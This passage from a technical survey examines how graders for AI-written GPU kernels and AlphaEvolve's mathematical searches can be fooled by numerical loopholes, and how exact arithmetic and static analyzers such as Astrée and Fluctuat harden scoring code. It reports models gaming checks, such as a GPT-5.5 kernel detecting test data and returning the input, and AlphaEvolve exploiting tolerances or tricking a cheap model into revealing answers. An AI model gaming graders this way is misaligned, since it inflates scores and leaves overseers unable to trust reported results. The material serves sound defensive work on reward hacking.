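KernelBench sets the tolerances a and r to the same value, now 10⁻⁴ for binary32 and 10⁻² for the 16-bit formats. They are needed because a correct kernel may add numbers in a different order and so round differently. The comparison function treats a NaN as different from every ordinary number, so a kernel that returns a NaN on a test input fails.

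### How an output of zeros passes

If every correct entry is smaller than a, an output of all zeros passes. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) found this fault in 4 of the 60 KernelBench problems it used.

| Problem | Largest correct entry | Zeros pass in bfloat16 | Zeros pass in binary32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.0000040 | Yes | Yes |
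| Frobenius norm | 0.000040 | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum | 0.0036 | Yes | No |
| L2 norm | 0.0068 | Yes | No |

Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The rows in this problem have 393,216 entries, so the average share is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1/4,000 of the bfloat16 tolerance. Two kernels in the study's own results passed without computing the right answer.

One AI-written program scored 1.741×. It split each row into 384 blocks of 1,024 entries and applied softmax to each block separately, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. A typical entry was 384 times too large, but it was only about 0.001, so the error was well within the tolerance. The team believed for two days that this was its best result.

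The other kernel scored 283× and wrote only 0.3% of its output. Each row summed to 0.0026, the amount 1,024 correct entries would contribute, so the kernel may have filled only one block per row. The team investigated only because such a speed was physically impossible. KernelBench's separate check for cheating didn't flag either kernel, because it looks for calls to existing libraries and these kernels made none.

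Nobody had trained the models against this score. The kernels came from ordinary sampling, so they show how easily a model can trigger the fault by accident, rather than how an optimizer would exploit it. But reinforcement learning can strengthen a mistake that already appears by chance.

### Measuring the error against the size of the answer

Agarwal and colleagues propose dividing the error by the size of the correct output:

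relative error = ‖output − reference‖ / ‖reference‖

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A kernel passes if its relative error is below 0.02 and its largest error is below 5% of the largest correct entry. An output of zeros has a relative error of exactly 1, however small the correct entries are. The kernel that worked in blocks has a relative error of about 383.

The proposal adds two more tests. One compares the share of the output that the kernel wrote with the share of nonzero entries in the reference. The other checks a property the answer must have, such as softmax rows summing to 1. The paper states that any one of its checks catches both kernels, but the kernel that worked in blocks apparently filled its whole output, so counting written entries should not catch it. The count can still catch errors that the size tests miss. If a correct output has one entry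 of 1 and a thousand entries of 0.0001, a kernel that writes only the large entry has a relative error of 0.003 and passes the size tests.

Relative error fails when the correct output is zero, because it divides by that output. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) identified three KernelBench problems whose correct output is always zero. One of them replaces positive numbers with 0 and then clips the result to between 0 and 1, which leaves only 0. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 detected this in all three problems, returned zeros and scored between 34× and 235×. The answers were right, but a relative-error test would compute 0/0 for them. The team removed the problems from its benchmark.

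A floor on the denominator avoids 0/0 but can make correct kernels look wrong. When Agarwal and colleagues used a floor of 10⁻¹² in their relative error, three correct kernels appeared to be off by a factor of 10¹¹. The paper doesn't give the formula, but this number is consistent with dividing entry by entry. If an entry's correct value is 0, a rounding difference of 0.1 is divided by 10⁻¹², which gives 10¹¹. Dividing by the size of the whole output avoids this unless that size is also close to zero. The floor, like other denominator guards, has to suit the scale of the problem.

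The original fault is also easy to repeat. In the team's first draft of a new benchmark, one problem's largest correct entry was 0.0125, barely above the tolerance of 0.01. After the team changed the starting values, the largest entry in every problem was at least 38.9 times the tolerance.

Tightening a fixed tolerance can also distort scores. When Zhang and colleagues reduced theirs from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, GPT-5.5's pass rate on the simplest problems fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speedup on the problems it passed rose from 0.90× to 1.25×. The average rose because the stricter test removed problems that add up many numbers, where valid kernels can differ by more than 10⁻⁴ and speedups tend to be low.

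### Kernels that fail on inputs nobody tried

Random numbers between 0 and 1 rarely cause an overflow or a NaN. To look for such faults, *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) ran ten stricter tests on 2,638 kernels that another project's grader had accepted. It compared the results with KernelBench's original check, which used a tolerance of 10⁻² and five random inputs of one fixed shape.

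| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench check accepts | 985 | 1,487 |
| KernelBench check rejects | 14 | 152 |

KernelBench's check accepted 2,472 kernels, but the verifier rejected 60% of them. The most common fault, found in 868 of the 2,638 kernels, was failing to return NaN or infinity where PyTorch does, usually by returning an ordinary number instead. The verifier found these cases by putting NaNs and infinities in the inputs.

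Whether all 868 kernels are defective is debatable. A programmer who expects only finite inputs may not care what happens to a NaN, and the fault could not have changed these kernels' answers on KernelBench's finite inputs. Shah and Shrestha argue that a replacement for a PyTorch function should behave as the original does. Their own experience supports this, since their kernels produced NaNs twice during development and the team found the bugs because the code passed the NaNs on. Even without the NaN test, the verifier would have found a fault in 42.9% of the kernels.

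The 1,487 rejections are only a rough count of broken programs. Shah and Shrestha examined 31 disputed cases by hand and judged 16 to be broken outright. Another 8 had real errors that mattered only under a tighter tolerance, and 7 were outside the scope of the tests.

One accepted RMSNorm kernel returned NaN for a finite input of 10⁶. RMSNorm divides each number in a row by the row's root mean square, so a row of equal positive numbers should become a row of ones. The paper doesn't explain the NaN. An ordinary binary32 calculation should have worked, because binary32 can easily store 10¹², the square of the input. A conversion to binary16 would explain the result, though this is only a guess. Because 10⁶ exceeds that format's limit of 65,504, the input and its root mean square would both become infinite, and ∞/∞ is NaN. KernelBench's check would miss the fault whatever its cause, because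 it doesn't include such large inputs.

Most mishandled NaNs are probably accidental. Zhang and colleagues had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, review the code of 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after stricter testing. Both models flagged 6 kernels. GPT-5.5 alone flagged another 34, mostly because those kernels treated NaNs or other edge cases differently from PyTorch, for example by using a maximum function that ignores NaN. The team concluded that these 34 were not intentional exploits. The team did not count the NaN cases separately, and intent is hard to judge from code alone.

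### How underflow and cancellation can raise a speed score

One of the six kernels that both reviewers flagged was fast because of underflow. The task was to compute the running product along rows of 32,768 numbers between 0 and 1. In binary32, the product typically underflows to zero after about 100 numbers, so nearly all of PyTorch's output is zeros. GPT-5.5's kernel, which scored 4.3×, filled the output with zeros in advance and stopped working on a row once its product reached zero.

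Zhang and colleagues classed this as a genuine hack, although the kernel's output is correct for finite inputs, because a product that has reached zero stays there unless a NaN or infinity follows. The measured speed is misleading, because if the inputs were all close to 1, nothing would underflow and the kernel would have to process every number. The team's hidden tests could not expose this, because they used varied inputs only to check correctness and always measured speed on the original inputs. When the team removed the test inputs from the prompt, the model wrote a general kernel.

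The fixed tolerance would allow an even cruder shortcut on this problem. After 30 numbers, the product is almost certain to be below the team's tolerance of 10⁻³ in every row, so a kernel could compute only the first 30 entries per row, leave the other 32,738 at zero and pass.

A speed score can also favor less accurate formulas. Another GPT-5.5 kernel computed a variance with the cancellation-prone formula mean(x²) − mean(x)². Its error was below 10⁻⁴ on the standard inputs but reached 0.236 when Zhang and colleagues tripled them. They report that leading language models consistently use this formula because it reads memory fewer times.

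### A score with time in the denominator

A speedup is a ratio of running times, so a kernel that skips nearly all its work can get a very large score. The highest in Zhang and colleagues' study was 374×, for a kernel that was supposed to compute ReLU. ReLU changes only negative numbers, and all the test inputs were positive, so the correct output was the same as the input. GPT-5.5's kernel detected the shape of the test data and returned the input unchanged. The score did not come from an arithmetic error, and testing the kernel on negative numbers showed that it did not compute ReLU.

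The averaging method determines how much one such kernel inflates a benchmark's overall score. If 99 kernels score 1× and one scores 374×, the ordinary average is 4.73×, while the geometric mean, which KernelBench-Verified uses, is 1.06×.

Graders can also reject impossibly short run times. The softmax input and output each take up 3.2 gigabytes in bfloat16, so a kernel that does all the work has to move at least 6.4 gigabytes. At 1.5 terabytes per second, roughly what Agarwal and colleagues treat as achievable on their hardware, that takes about 4.3 milliseconds. Any much shorter time means the kernel skipped work or the timer failed.

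Shah and Shrestha limited the effect of speed on their training reward. A kernel that failed to compile earned 0, and one that failed any test normally earned 0.1. A correct kernel earned between 0.5 and 4, depending on the logarithm of its speedup, so no wrong kernel could outscore a correct one. In a trial of 320 edits by a language model, the verifier caught all 37 that ran but made the kernel incorrect. The trial is weak evidence of how well the tests would work against a strong optimizer, because 208 of the edits could not be applied and none beat the baseline.

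The speedup ratio also depends on the baseline. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43× to 0.88× when Zhang and colleagues added their hidden tests and let the PyTorch baseline use a faster matrix multiplication mode. The faster baseline accounted for most of the drop on the more complex problems.

### AlphaEvolve's loopholes

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites programs and an evolutionary search keeps those that score well. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems and described a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited loopholes in the graders instead of finding solutions. Some exploits were not numerical, such as tricking a cheap language model into revealing an answer. The numerical ones have different causes and need different repairs.

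A *discretization* loophole arises when a condition must hold everywhere but the grader tests it only at selected points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the grader checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at each of these points, but it falls to −1 halfway between them. Higher precision wouldn't help, because the grader already computes each value correctly. The grader needs information about the function between the points, for instance a limit on how fast it can change.

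A grader's numerical tolerance can create a loophole similar to the KernelBench fault. *Math discovery at scale* (Tao, 2025) describes a search for polygons in which every vertex has four other vertices at equal distances from it. The grader accepted distances that agreed to high numerical precision, so AlphaEvolve placed many of the points in almost the same location. If four points lie within 10⁻¹² of each other, their distances from any other point differ by at most 10⁻¹², and the grader counts those distances as equal. Tao recommends using exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges guaranteed to contain the true values, and scoring the worst case whenever a result is uncertain.

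The team followed this advice for the moving sofa problem, where the goal is to find the largest shape that can move around a corner in a corridor. A grader that checks only selected moments could miss the shape cutting through a wall between those moments. The team's grader counted only the parts of the shape that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the movement. For a three-dimensional version, AlphaEvolve found a shape with a proven volume of at least 1.81 and an estimated volume of 1.84. The proven figure is less than 2% below the estimate and still exceeds the estimated volume of the best earlier candidate, about 1.77.

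Georgiev and colleagues also had trouble with accumulated error. They report that standard libraries for intersecting solid shapes often "blew up" after thousands of intersections, so they represented the sofa as a cloud of points instead.

In some problems, the team let AlphaEvolve choose how finely to divide a continuous calculation. Cheney's soft robots had a similar influence over their simulator's time step, which led to an exploit. Tao reports that letting AlphaEvolve choose worked well, provided that the score accounted for the largest error the chosen division could cause, so that a coarse division gave no advantage.

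### Rechecking a score exactly

Exact rational arithmetic stores each number as a fraction of two whole numbers, so addition, subtraction, multiplication and division never round. It is usually too slow for a whole search, but it can check the best result. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) used it this way to check an upper bound on ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication. The best possible method multiplies two large n × n matrices in roughly n^ω operations. The school method gives an exponent of 3, and they lowered the best proven upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177.

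The improvement is only 0.00016, so a small numerical error could have created it. The proof requires an inequality of the form

E + M × Ω ≥ 8 × log₂ 7

where Ω is the claimed bound, and E and M depend on nearly 7 million numbers chosen by the optimizer. An error that makes E or M too large would make the bound look better than it is. The final check removes this risk:

1. It rounds the optimizer's solution to fractions that still satisfy the other conditions of the proof.
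2. It computes the remaining quantities exactly from these fractions.
3. It replaces each logarithm with a fraction on the unfavorable side. For example, log₂ 7 is 2.80735..., so the right-hand side gets a slightly larger fraction.

If the inequality holds after these replacements, it also holds for the true logarithms. A tiny error in a logarithm can change a result that depends on a threshold. In Python, `math.log(1000, 10)` gives 2.9999999999999996, so a program that rounds this down counts two factors of ten in 1,000 instead of three.

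Some exact checks are fast enough to run during the search. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) searched for spacecraft controllers together with certificates, mathematical functions that prove a controller has a required property. For docking and for pursuing a moving target, they checked each certificate by factoring small matrices in exact fractions and confirming that certain numbers, called pivots, were positive. Exact arithmetic avoids rounding errors that could turn a pivot of −10⁻¹⁷ into a positive number. The check takes milliseconds, while a language model takes seconds to minutes to propose new candidates. The team used floating-point checks while searching for controllers of a spacecraft's orientation, a harder problem, then rechecked every reported winner exactly.

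Leaving all checks until the end of a search can result in few or no valid candidates. In one docking experiment, a search that favored certified candidates found new certified designs in every run, while the same search without this rule found none. When Jain and colleagues later looked for certificates for the 9,399 controllers from the unverified search, they found 2. A search that exploits a numerical fault could also end with no valid candidate, although rounding errors did not cause the missing certificates in this experiment.

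Exact arithmetic also can't correct for an inaccurate model. The certificates were valid only for the model they described, and the ranking of the best pursuit controllers changed when the team replaced Euler's method with one that computes the motion exactly while thrust is held constant over each step.

Exact rechecking is most practical when the answer is a finite list of numbers and the score takes only moderate arithmetic to compute. Inequalities with some room to spare are the easiest to check, because rounding the solution to fractions doesn't break them. Equalities are harder because the exact solution may involve irrational numbers, such as √2, the diagonal of a unit square. Checking a polygon with exactly equal distances may therefore need symbolic algebra.

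Long simulations usually can't be recomputed exactly, because the number of digits roughly doubles each time a program squares a fraction. After 40 squarings, a short fraction can need about a trillion digits. A kernel's running time is a measurement, so it can't be recomputed exactly either, but it can be measured again under controlled conditions. When Agarwal and colleagues did this, three of the speedups they had recorded did not hold up.

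## How does Astrée prove that code cannot overflow or divide by zero?

Exact rechecking covers only the answers that someone rechecks. Ruling out a fault for every possible input requires analyzing the code itself, which Astrée does for C and C++ programs. It reads the source code without running it and tries to prove that no execution can overflow, divide by zero or cause certain other errors. Where it can't find a proof, it prints a warning.

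The École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing Astrée in 2001, and its first major use was on Airbus flight-control software. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the tool signals every possible error of the kinds it covers, but occasionally signals one that cannot happen. These false alarms are hard to avoid. Monniaux (2018), in *Applying the Z-transform for the static analysis of floating-point numerical filters*, recalls the classic result that, unless memory is finite, no method can at once always finish, work without human help, miss no errors and raise no false alarms.

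### Running a program on ranges

Astrée's method, *abstract interpretation*, replaces each number in a program with a description of all the values it could have. The simplest description is a range. If x lies between 1 and 2 and y between 10 and 20, then x + y lies between 11 and 22. Miné, in *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors*, gives rules for the basic operations:

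- Addition adds the two lower ends and the two upper ends.
- Subtraction takes the first lower end minus the second upper end, and the first upper end minus the second lower end.
- Multiplication computes all four products of the ends and keeps the smallest and largest.
- Division does the same with quotients, but reports an error if the divisor's range contains 0.

After each operation, Astrée rounds the lower end of the range of possible values down and the upper end up, so the range contains the program's result whichever way the computer rounds.

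At an `if`, the analysis follows both branches and merges their results into one range that covers both. Merging can cause a false alarm. Suppose a program sets `direction` to 1 when a robot moves forward and to −1 otherwise, then divides by it. The merged range, −1 to 1, contains 0, although `direction` is never 0. *The ASTRÉE Analyzer* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2005) describes a remedy called trace partitioning, which analyzes the two cases separately.

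### A distance reward, worked by hand

Suppose the robot arm moves in a plane, and its gripper is dx meters from the target in one direction and dy in the other, each between −1 and 1. The reward is 1/d, where d = √(dx² + dy²). In binary32, the analysis runs as follows:

1. Both dx² and dy² lie between 0 and 1.
2. Their sum lies between 0 and 2.
3. The square root of 2 is 1.41421356..., which binary32 cannot store, so the analyzer rounds it up. The range of d is 0 to 1.4142137.
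4. This range contains 0, so the analyzer warns about the division.

The warning is correct because d is 0 when the gripper is exactly on the target. These five operations cover about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ pairs of inputs.

Suppose the code divides by max(d, 0.05) instead. The divisor lies between 0.05 and 1.4142137, so the division is safe and the reward lies between about 0.707 and 20.000002. The upper bound slightly exceeds 20 because binary32 can't store 0.05 exactly, and the analyzer has to allow for the nearest storable number below it.

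Step 1 needs a special rule for squares. If the analyzer applies the ordinary multiplication rule to `dx * dx`, it computes a range of −1 to 1, because that rule treats the two factors as independent. The sum then ranges from −2 to 2, and the analyzer also gives a false warning about the square root of a negative number.

The proof also holds only if the inputs stay within the ranges the user supplies. The version of Astrée that Cousot and colleagues describe assumes that inputs are never NaN. If a simulation becomes unstable and dx reaches 10²⁰, its square overflows in binary32 and the proof no longer applies. The reward code therefore has to check at run time that dx and dy are finite and within their declared ranges. Alternatively, the user can declare a wider range. With MuJoCo's limit of 10¹⁰, the squares reach at most 10²⁰, which binary32 can store. In binary16, the square overflows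 once dx reaches 256.

### When a nonzero distance becomes zero

Testing that dx and dy are not both 0 doesn't prevent the division by zero, because squaring can underflow. In binary32, if dx is 10⁻³⁰ and dy is 0, dx² rounds to 0, so d is 0 and the reward is infinite.

In binary16, squares of numbers below about 0.00017 round to zero, so a gripper that misses by 0.1 millimeters (0.0001 meters) in each direction has a computed distance of exactly 0.

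Bagnara and colleagues call this a *hard underflow*, meaning that an operation on ordinary numbers returns zero when the true result is not zero, an error of 100%. They found one in the same GNU function that turns −∞ into NaN. The function's guard reports an underflow for nonzero arguments smaller than about 6.7 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, but an argument exactly at that limit passes the guard, and its square is computed as zero.

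Miné's method treats overflow, division by zero and invalid operations as errors, but not rounding or underflow. It still warns about the division in the distance reward, because the range of d includes 0. A reviewer who sees the test on dx and dy might wrongly dismiss that warning as a false alarm.

The table lists the effects of other tests on the distance. It assumes binary32 and an analyzer that uses each test to narrow the range of d as far as possible.

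| Code before the division | Range of the divisor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 to 1.4142137 | Warning: division by zero |
| Divide only if d > 0 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ to 1.4142137 | Warning: overflow |
| Divide only if dx² + dy² > 0 | 3.7 × 10⁻²³ to 1.4142137 | No warning; reward up to 2.7 × 10²² |
| Divide by max(d, 0.05) | 0.05 to 1.4142137 | No warning; reward up to 20.000002 |

The overflow warning for d > 0 is a false alarm. The smallest positive number in binary32 is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and its square root is 3.7 × 10⁻²³, so d can never be small enough for 1/d to overflow.

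The test on dx² + dy² is more worrying because the analyzer correctly proves that the code has no overflow and no division by zero, yet the code can still return a reward of 2.7 × 10²². To catch this, the programmer has to state what a reasonable reward is. Astrée also checks assertions, so asserting that the reward is at most 100 would produce a warning here, but not in the version that uses max(d, 0.05).

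### Keeping track of how variables are related

Plain ranges treat each appearance of a variable as if it could have a different value. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of x − 0.2x, with x between 0 and 1. Subtracting the ranges gives −0.2 to 1, but the expression equals 0.8x, so its true range is 0 to 0.8. If a program divided by x − 0.2x + 0.1, the calculated range of the divisor would include 0 and cause a false alarm.

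Replacing x − 0.2x with 0.8x is valid for real numbers, but floating-point arithmetic rounds after each operation, so the two expressions can give slightly different results. Miné's solution is to replace each floating-point operation with the exact operation plus an allowance for its error. For addition, Cousot and colleagues write this as:

computed sum = x + y + e, where |e| ≤ r × |x + y| + a

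The relative term r covers ordinary rounding. Miné sets r to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ for binary32, which is large enough for every rounding direction. The tiny absolute term a covers underflow, where the error can be as large as the result.

Once the errors are written out, the analyzer can combine the terms in x by ordinary algebra. For x − 0.25x, Miné's method gives x times a number very close to 0.75, plus or minus about 2 × 10⁻³⁸. The method also works across several lines of code, because the analyzer stores the expression assigned to each variable.

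Astrée still uses plain ranges to look for errors. In the published design, it uses the simplified expression to narrow a result's range only after this check finds no possible error in the calculation. A programmer can therefore avoid some false alarms by storing a denominator in its own variable before dividing by it, so that Astrée can narrow the denominator's range before checking the division.

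Some proofs need facts about how two variables relate. Cousot and colleagues give the example of a rate limiter, code whose output follows an input but can change by at most 16 per step. If the input stays between −128 and 128, so does the output. Plain ranges can't show this because they don't record how the output relates to the input. The output's computed range grows by 16 at each end on every step, until the analyzer warns of an overflow.

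Astrée handles such code with *octagons*, which are sets of inequalities of the form ±x ± y ≤ c. With two variables, these inequalities outline a shape with up to eight sides. Miné's version proved that the output stays between −136 and 136, and the version Cousot and colleagues describe proved that it stays between −261 and 261. Neither range is the tightest possible, but both rule out an overflow. Octagons become slow with many variables, so Astrée applies them to small groups, usually of three or four.

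### How the analysis bounds a loop

An analyzer can't simply follow a loop that runs millions of times. Suppose reward code keeps a running score s that starts at 0 and changes at each step:

s = 0.99 × s + reward

If the reward is always between 0 and 20, s can approach 2,000 but never exceed it. Following the loop pass by pass gives upper limits of 20, 39.8, 59.4 and so on, which keep rising for more than a thousand passes.

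Astrée uses a shortcut called *widening*. When a limit rises, the analyzer raises it to the next value on a list of thresholds, such as the powers of two that Miné used. It then checks whether another pass stays within the new limit.

| Proposed upper limit for s | Largest s after another pass | Does the limit hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 51.7 | No |
| 64 | 83.4 | No |
| 128 | 146.7 | No |
| 256 | 273.4 | No |
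| 512 | 526.9 | No |
| 1,024 | 1,033.8 | No |
| 2,048 | 2,047.5 | Yes |

Any score of at most 2,048 leads to another score of at most 2,048, so the limit holds however long the loop runs. Cruder widening would raise the limit directly to infinity and cause a false overflow alarm here.

A plain total, such as total = total + reward, has no such limit, because every pass can add another 20. To bound it, the analysis needs a maximum number of steps. With 1,000 steps, the total is at most about 20,000. For flight software, the user supplies the maximum operating time, and Astrée uses it to bound counters and similar sums.

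The time limit also bounds slow drift from rounding. Cousot and colleagues analyze a running average of inputs between −20 and 20. In exact arithmetic, the average can't leave that range, but rounding can add a relative error of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ on each pass. Over 3.6 million passes, these errors could in principle multiply the average by 1.54. Astrée proves that it stays between −30.72 and 30.72.

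### Filters that ranges cannot bound

Control programs often smooth a noisy signal with a feedback filter, which computes each new output from earlier ones. For example:

new x = 1.5 × x − 0.7 × y + input

Here y is the value of x one step earlier. If the input stays between −1 and 1, x never goes beyond about ±9.3, but widening can't find any limit for it. Given only that x and y lie between −M and M, the analyzer has to allow for a new x as large as 1.5M + 0.7M + 1. This is more than M, so every threshold fails.

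The analysis fails because it has to allow for x = M and y = −M at the same time, which the filter never produces when M is its true limit. On a graph of x against y, the possible pairs rotate and shrink a little with each pass. If the analyzer encloses them in a rectangle, a corner always sticks out of the original rectangle after the rotation. Giving Astrée the correct range by hand wouldn't help, because the analyzer couldn't confirm that the next pass stays inside it.

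Blanchet and colleagues therefore enclosed the pairs in an ellipse. For a filter of the form new x = ax − by + t, where t is at most T in size, they showed that the condition

x² − axy + by² ≤ k

remains true after every pass if b is between 0 and 1, a² is less than 4b, and k is at least (T/(1 − √b))². In the example, a is 1.5, b is 0.7 and T is 1, so k is about 37.5 and x stays within ±13.8. Astrée enlarges the ellipse slightly to allow for rounding.

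Monniaux describes a tighter method that adds up the largest effect each past input can have on the current output. If we ignore rounding, the sum gives the true limit of 9.3 for the example.

### What Astrée reports and what happens after a warning

Astrée first searches without printing anything for ranges that hold throughout every loop. Then it goes through the program once more and prints a warning wherever an operation could fail. AbsInt's *Astrée*, a leaflet from the company that sells the tool, lists the main faults:

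- division by zero and arithmetic overflow
- array accesses out of bounds
- invalid pointers and memory leaks
- reads of variables that have no value yet
- data races and deadlocks between parallel threads

Astrée can also warn when an integer wraps around after an overflow. Such wraparound is one of the two explanations for the perfect scores in Feldt's aircraft simulator, although the simulator was written in Java, which Astrée doesn't analyze.

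Blanchet and colleagues report that after a warning, Astrée continues with only the error-free results. This prevents one fault from causing hundreds of further warnings, but also limits what the rest of the analysis proves. For example, a program might compute r = 1/d and then r − r. If d is 0 and the computer returns infinity, r − r is NaN. The analysis described in 2003 warns about the division, then continues as if r were finite and finds nothing wrong with the subtraction. A programmer who ignores the first warning therefore can't rely on the absence of later ones.

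The current version of Astrée apparently also accounts for infinities and NaNs, including their effects on later calculations and comparisons (AbsInt, *Fast and sound static analysis*). Comparisons matter in reward code because a NaN can pass a badly written test.

### The record on Airbus software

The developers built Astrée for control software that a tool generates from engineers' diagrams. An early prototype raised no false alarms on such code. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues report in *Design and Implementation of a Special-Purpose Static Program Analyzer* (2002) that it analyzed 10,000 lines in less than a minute, tracking little more than the range of values each variable could take.

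To adapt the analyzer to larger programs, the team started with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could assume that nearly all warnings about it were false. They traced the warnings to their causes and improved the analyzer until few or no warnings were left.

Miné measured how much each technique contributed on an avionics program with 132,000 lines of C and about 5,000 floating-point variables. In the table, "simplification" means the algebraic method that turns x − 0.2x into 0.8x.

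| Techniques used | Warnings | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ranges | 922 | 27 minutes |
| Ranges and simplification | 825 | 67 minutes |
| Ranges, simplification and octagons | 639 | 54 minutes |
| Ranges, simplification and filter methods | 363 | 149 minutes |
| All of these | 6 | 76 minutes |

Octagons and filter methods worked far better together than separately. Adding octagons to the filter methods also halved the running time, because the analyzer found stable loop limits after 72 passes instead of 211. Miné's team removed the last six warnings by changing three lines of the program, without altering what it did.

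According to École Normale Supérieure, Astrée proved in November 2003 that the Airbus A340's primary flight-control software, which is 132,000 lines long, was free of run-time errors. The analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. Airbus then used Astrée on the A380 before its first flight in April 2005. Cousot and colleagues report no false alarms on programs of 70,000, 226,000 and 400,000 lines. Analyzing the largest took just under 12 hours.

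These results come from the tool's developers, who had adapted it to this kind of software. The programs used no dynamic memory allocation, and the 2005 version did not support unlimited recursion or calls to C libraries. General-purpose analyzers raise far more false alarms, typically on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations, according to École Normale Supérieure. Blanchet and colleagues estimate that even at a 5% rate, checking the alarms by hand for a few hundred thousand lines of code would take several person-years.

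Astrée's record is strong evidence that a sound analysis can handle large numerical programs. It is weaker evidence of how many false alarms an analyzer would raise on reward code it hasn't been adapted to.

### Astrée today

AbsInt has sold Astrée commercially since December 2009 and extended it to C++ in 2020. It now supports C++98 through C++23, and AbsInt's *Astrée and RuleChecker release 25.04* (2025) added the C++23 support. The company warns that heavy use of C++'s more abstract features, such as its template library, can make the analysis slow or imprecise. Physics engines that rely on these features would probably be hard to analyze.

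AbsInt says customers have analyzed projects of more than 10 million lines with Astrée, and it names Airbus, Bosch and the nuclear company Framatome among its users. In 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that Astrée met its criteria for sound analysis, and AbsInt says only one other tool did.

Sound static analysis is less common outside safety-critical software. *Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering*, a report on a seminar at the German research center Dagstuhl, describes limited adoption in desktop applications until web security revived interest. It lists programs that mix several languages as a continuing difficulty.

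### Rejecting formulas before scoring them

The closest precedent for using range analysis on scoring code comes from genetic programming. An evolved formula containing 1/(x − 2.5) might fit its training data well at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 but give enormous errors for new values near 2.5. Testing it on the training data wouldn't reveal these errors.

Keijzer (2003), in *Improving Symbolic Regression with Interval Arithmetic and Linear Scaling*, proposed checking each formula before scoring it:

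1. Find the smallest and largest value of each input in the training data.
2. Run the formula on these ranges.
3. Discard the formula if the range of any denominator contains 0.

If x is between 1 and 4, the denominator x − 2.5 ranges from −1.5 to 1.5. This range includes zero, so the search discards the formula. Protected division would keep the formula and change its result only when x = 2.5.

Keijzer combined this check with *linear scaling*, which multiplies each formula's output by one constant and adds another to fit the data as closely as possible. Keijzer reported that the two changes together greatly improved the accuracy of predictions and the reliability of the formulas, but we can't tell from this result how much of the improvement came from the range check.

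The main criticism is that the check also rejects harmless formulas. For example, 1/(1 + x × x) never divides by zero, because its denominator is at least 1. But if x lies between −2 and 2, the ordinary multiplication rule gives x × x a range of −4 to 4. The denominator then has a range of −3 to 5, which includes zero, so the search rejects the formula. This is the same function as the bounded distance reward 1/(1 + d²), one of the safest repairs of 1/d. A false alarm in Astrée takes some of a programmer's time, but in an automatic search it removes a good candidate without anyone noticing.

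Pennachin, Looks and de Vasconcelos (2010) replaced the ranges with affine forms, which record how quantities depend on each other. They reported that, on 15 problems, the search was more effective and more robust with affine forms than with ranges or protected operators. They also discarded formulas whose possible outputs were too far from the values in the training data. For reward code, this test is at least as useful as the check for division by zero, because it could reject a formula that returns 2.7 × 10²² without dividing by zero.

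Both methods take their input ranges from the training data, so their guarantees hold only within those ranges. If x was between 0 and 4 during training, a formula containing 1/(x − 5) passes the check but divides by zero when a new input equals 5. Reward code would have the same problem if a designer took the ranges from early training runs, because an optimizer may later reach states that none of those runs visited.

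## How does Fluctuat bound rounding error and trace its source?

Even if Astrée proves that a reward calculation never overflows or divides by zero, rounding error can still make the reward far from the value that the formula defines. Fluctuat, a static analyzer for numerical programs, bounds the difference between each variable's computed value and its value in exact arithmetic, and shows which lines of code cause that difference.

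The C code below rewards a program for running quickly. The clock counts microseconds and has been running for about 28 hours, so its readings are near 10¹¹.

```
float start   = 1.0e11 - 1;
float stop    = 1.0e11 + 1;
float elapsed = stop - start;
float reward  = 1 / fmax(elapsed, 0.01);
```

The program took 2 microseconds, so the reward should be 0.5. But near 10¹¹, neighboring binary32 numbers are 8,192 apart, and both clock readings round to 99,999,997,952. The computed time is 0, which the code raises to its floor of 0.01, so the reward is 100. Nothing overflows or divides by zero, so a search for exceptions misses the error. Readings up to 8 milliseconds apart can round to the same number, so a program that is 4,000 times slower can get the same reward. The two clock readings come from Putot's *Static Analysis of Numerical Programs and Systems* (2013), where the code has no floor and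 prints infinity.

Rerunning a calculation at higher precision often exposes rounding error, but the two runs can also agree on a wrong result. In *Towards an industrial use of FLUCTUAT on safety-critical avionics software*, Delmas, Goubault and colleagues quote a formula by Siegfried Rump that gives about 1.1726 in both binary32 and binary64 for one pair of inputs. The exact value is about −0.827, so both results have the wrong sign.

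### Affine forms

Fluctuat needs tighter ranges than plain intervals can give, because an error bound that is too loose is useless. It uses *affine forms*, which describe a quantity as a center plus weighted unknowns:

x = c + a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … + aₙeₙ

Each e stands for one source of uncertainty and lies between −1 and 1, so x lies within |a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ| of c. If two variables contain the same e, they depend on the same uncertainty, and it can cancel when the program subtracts one from the other.

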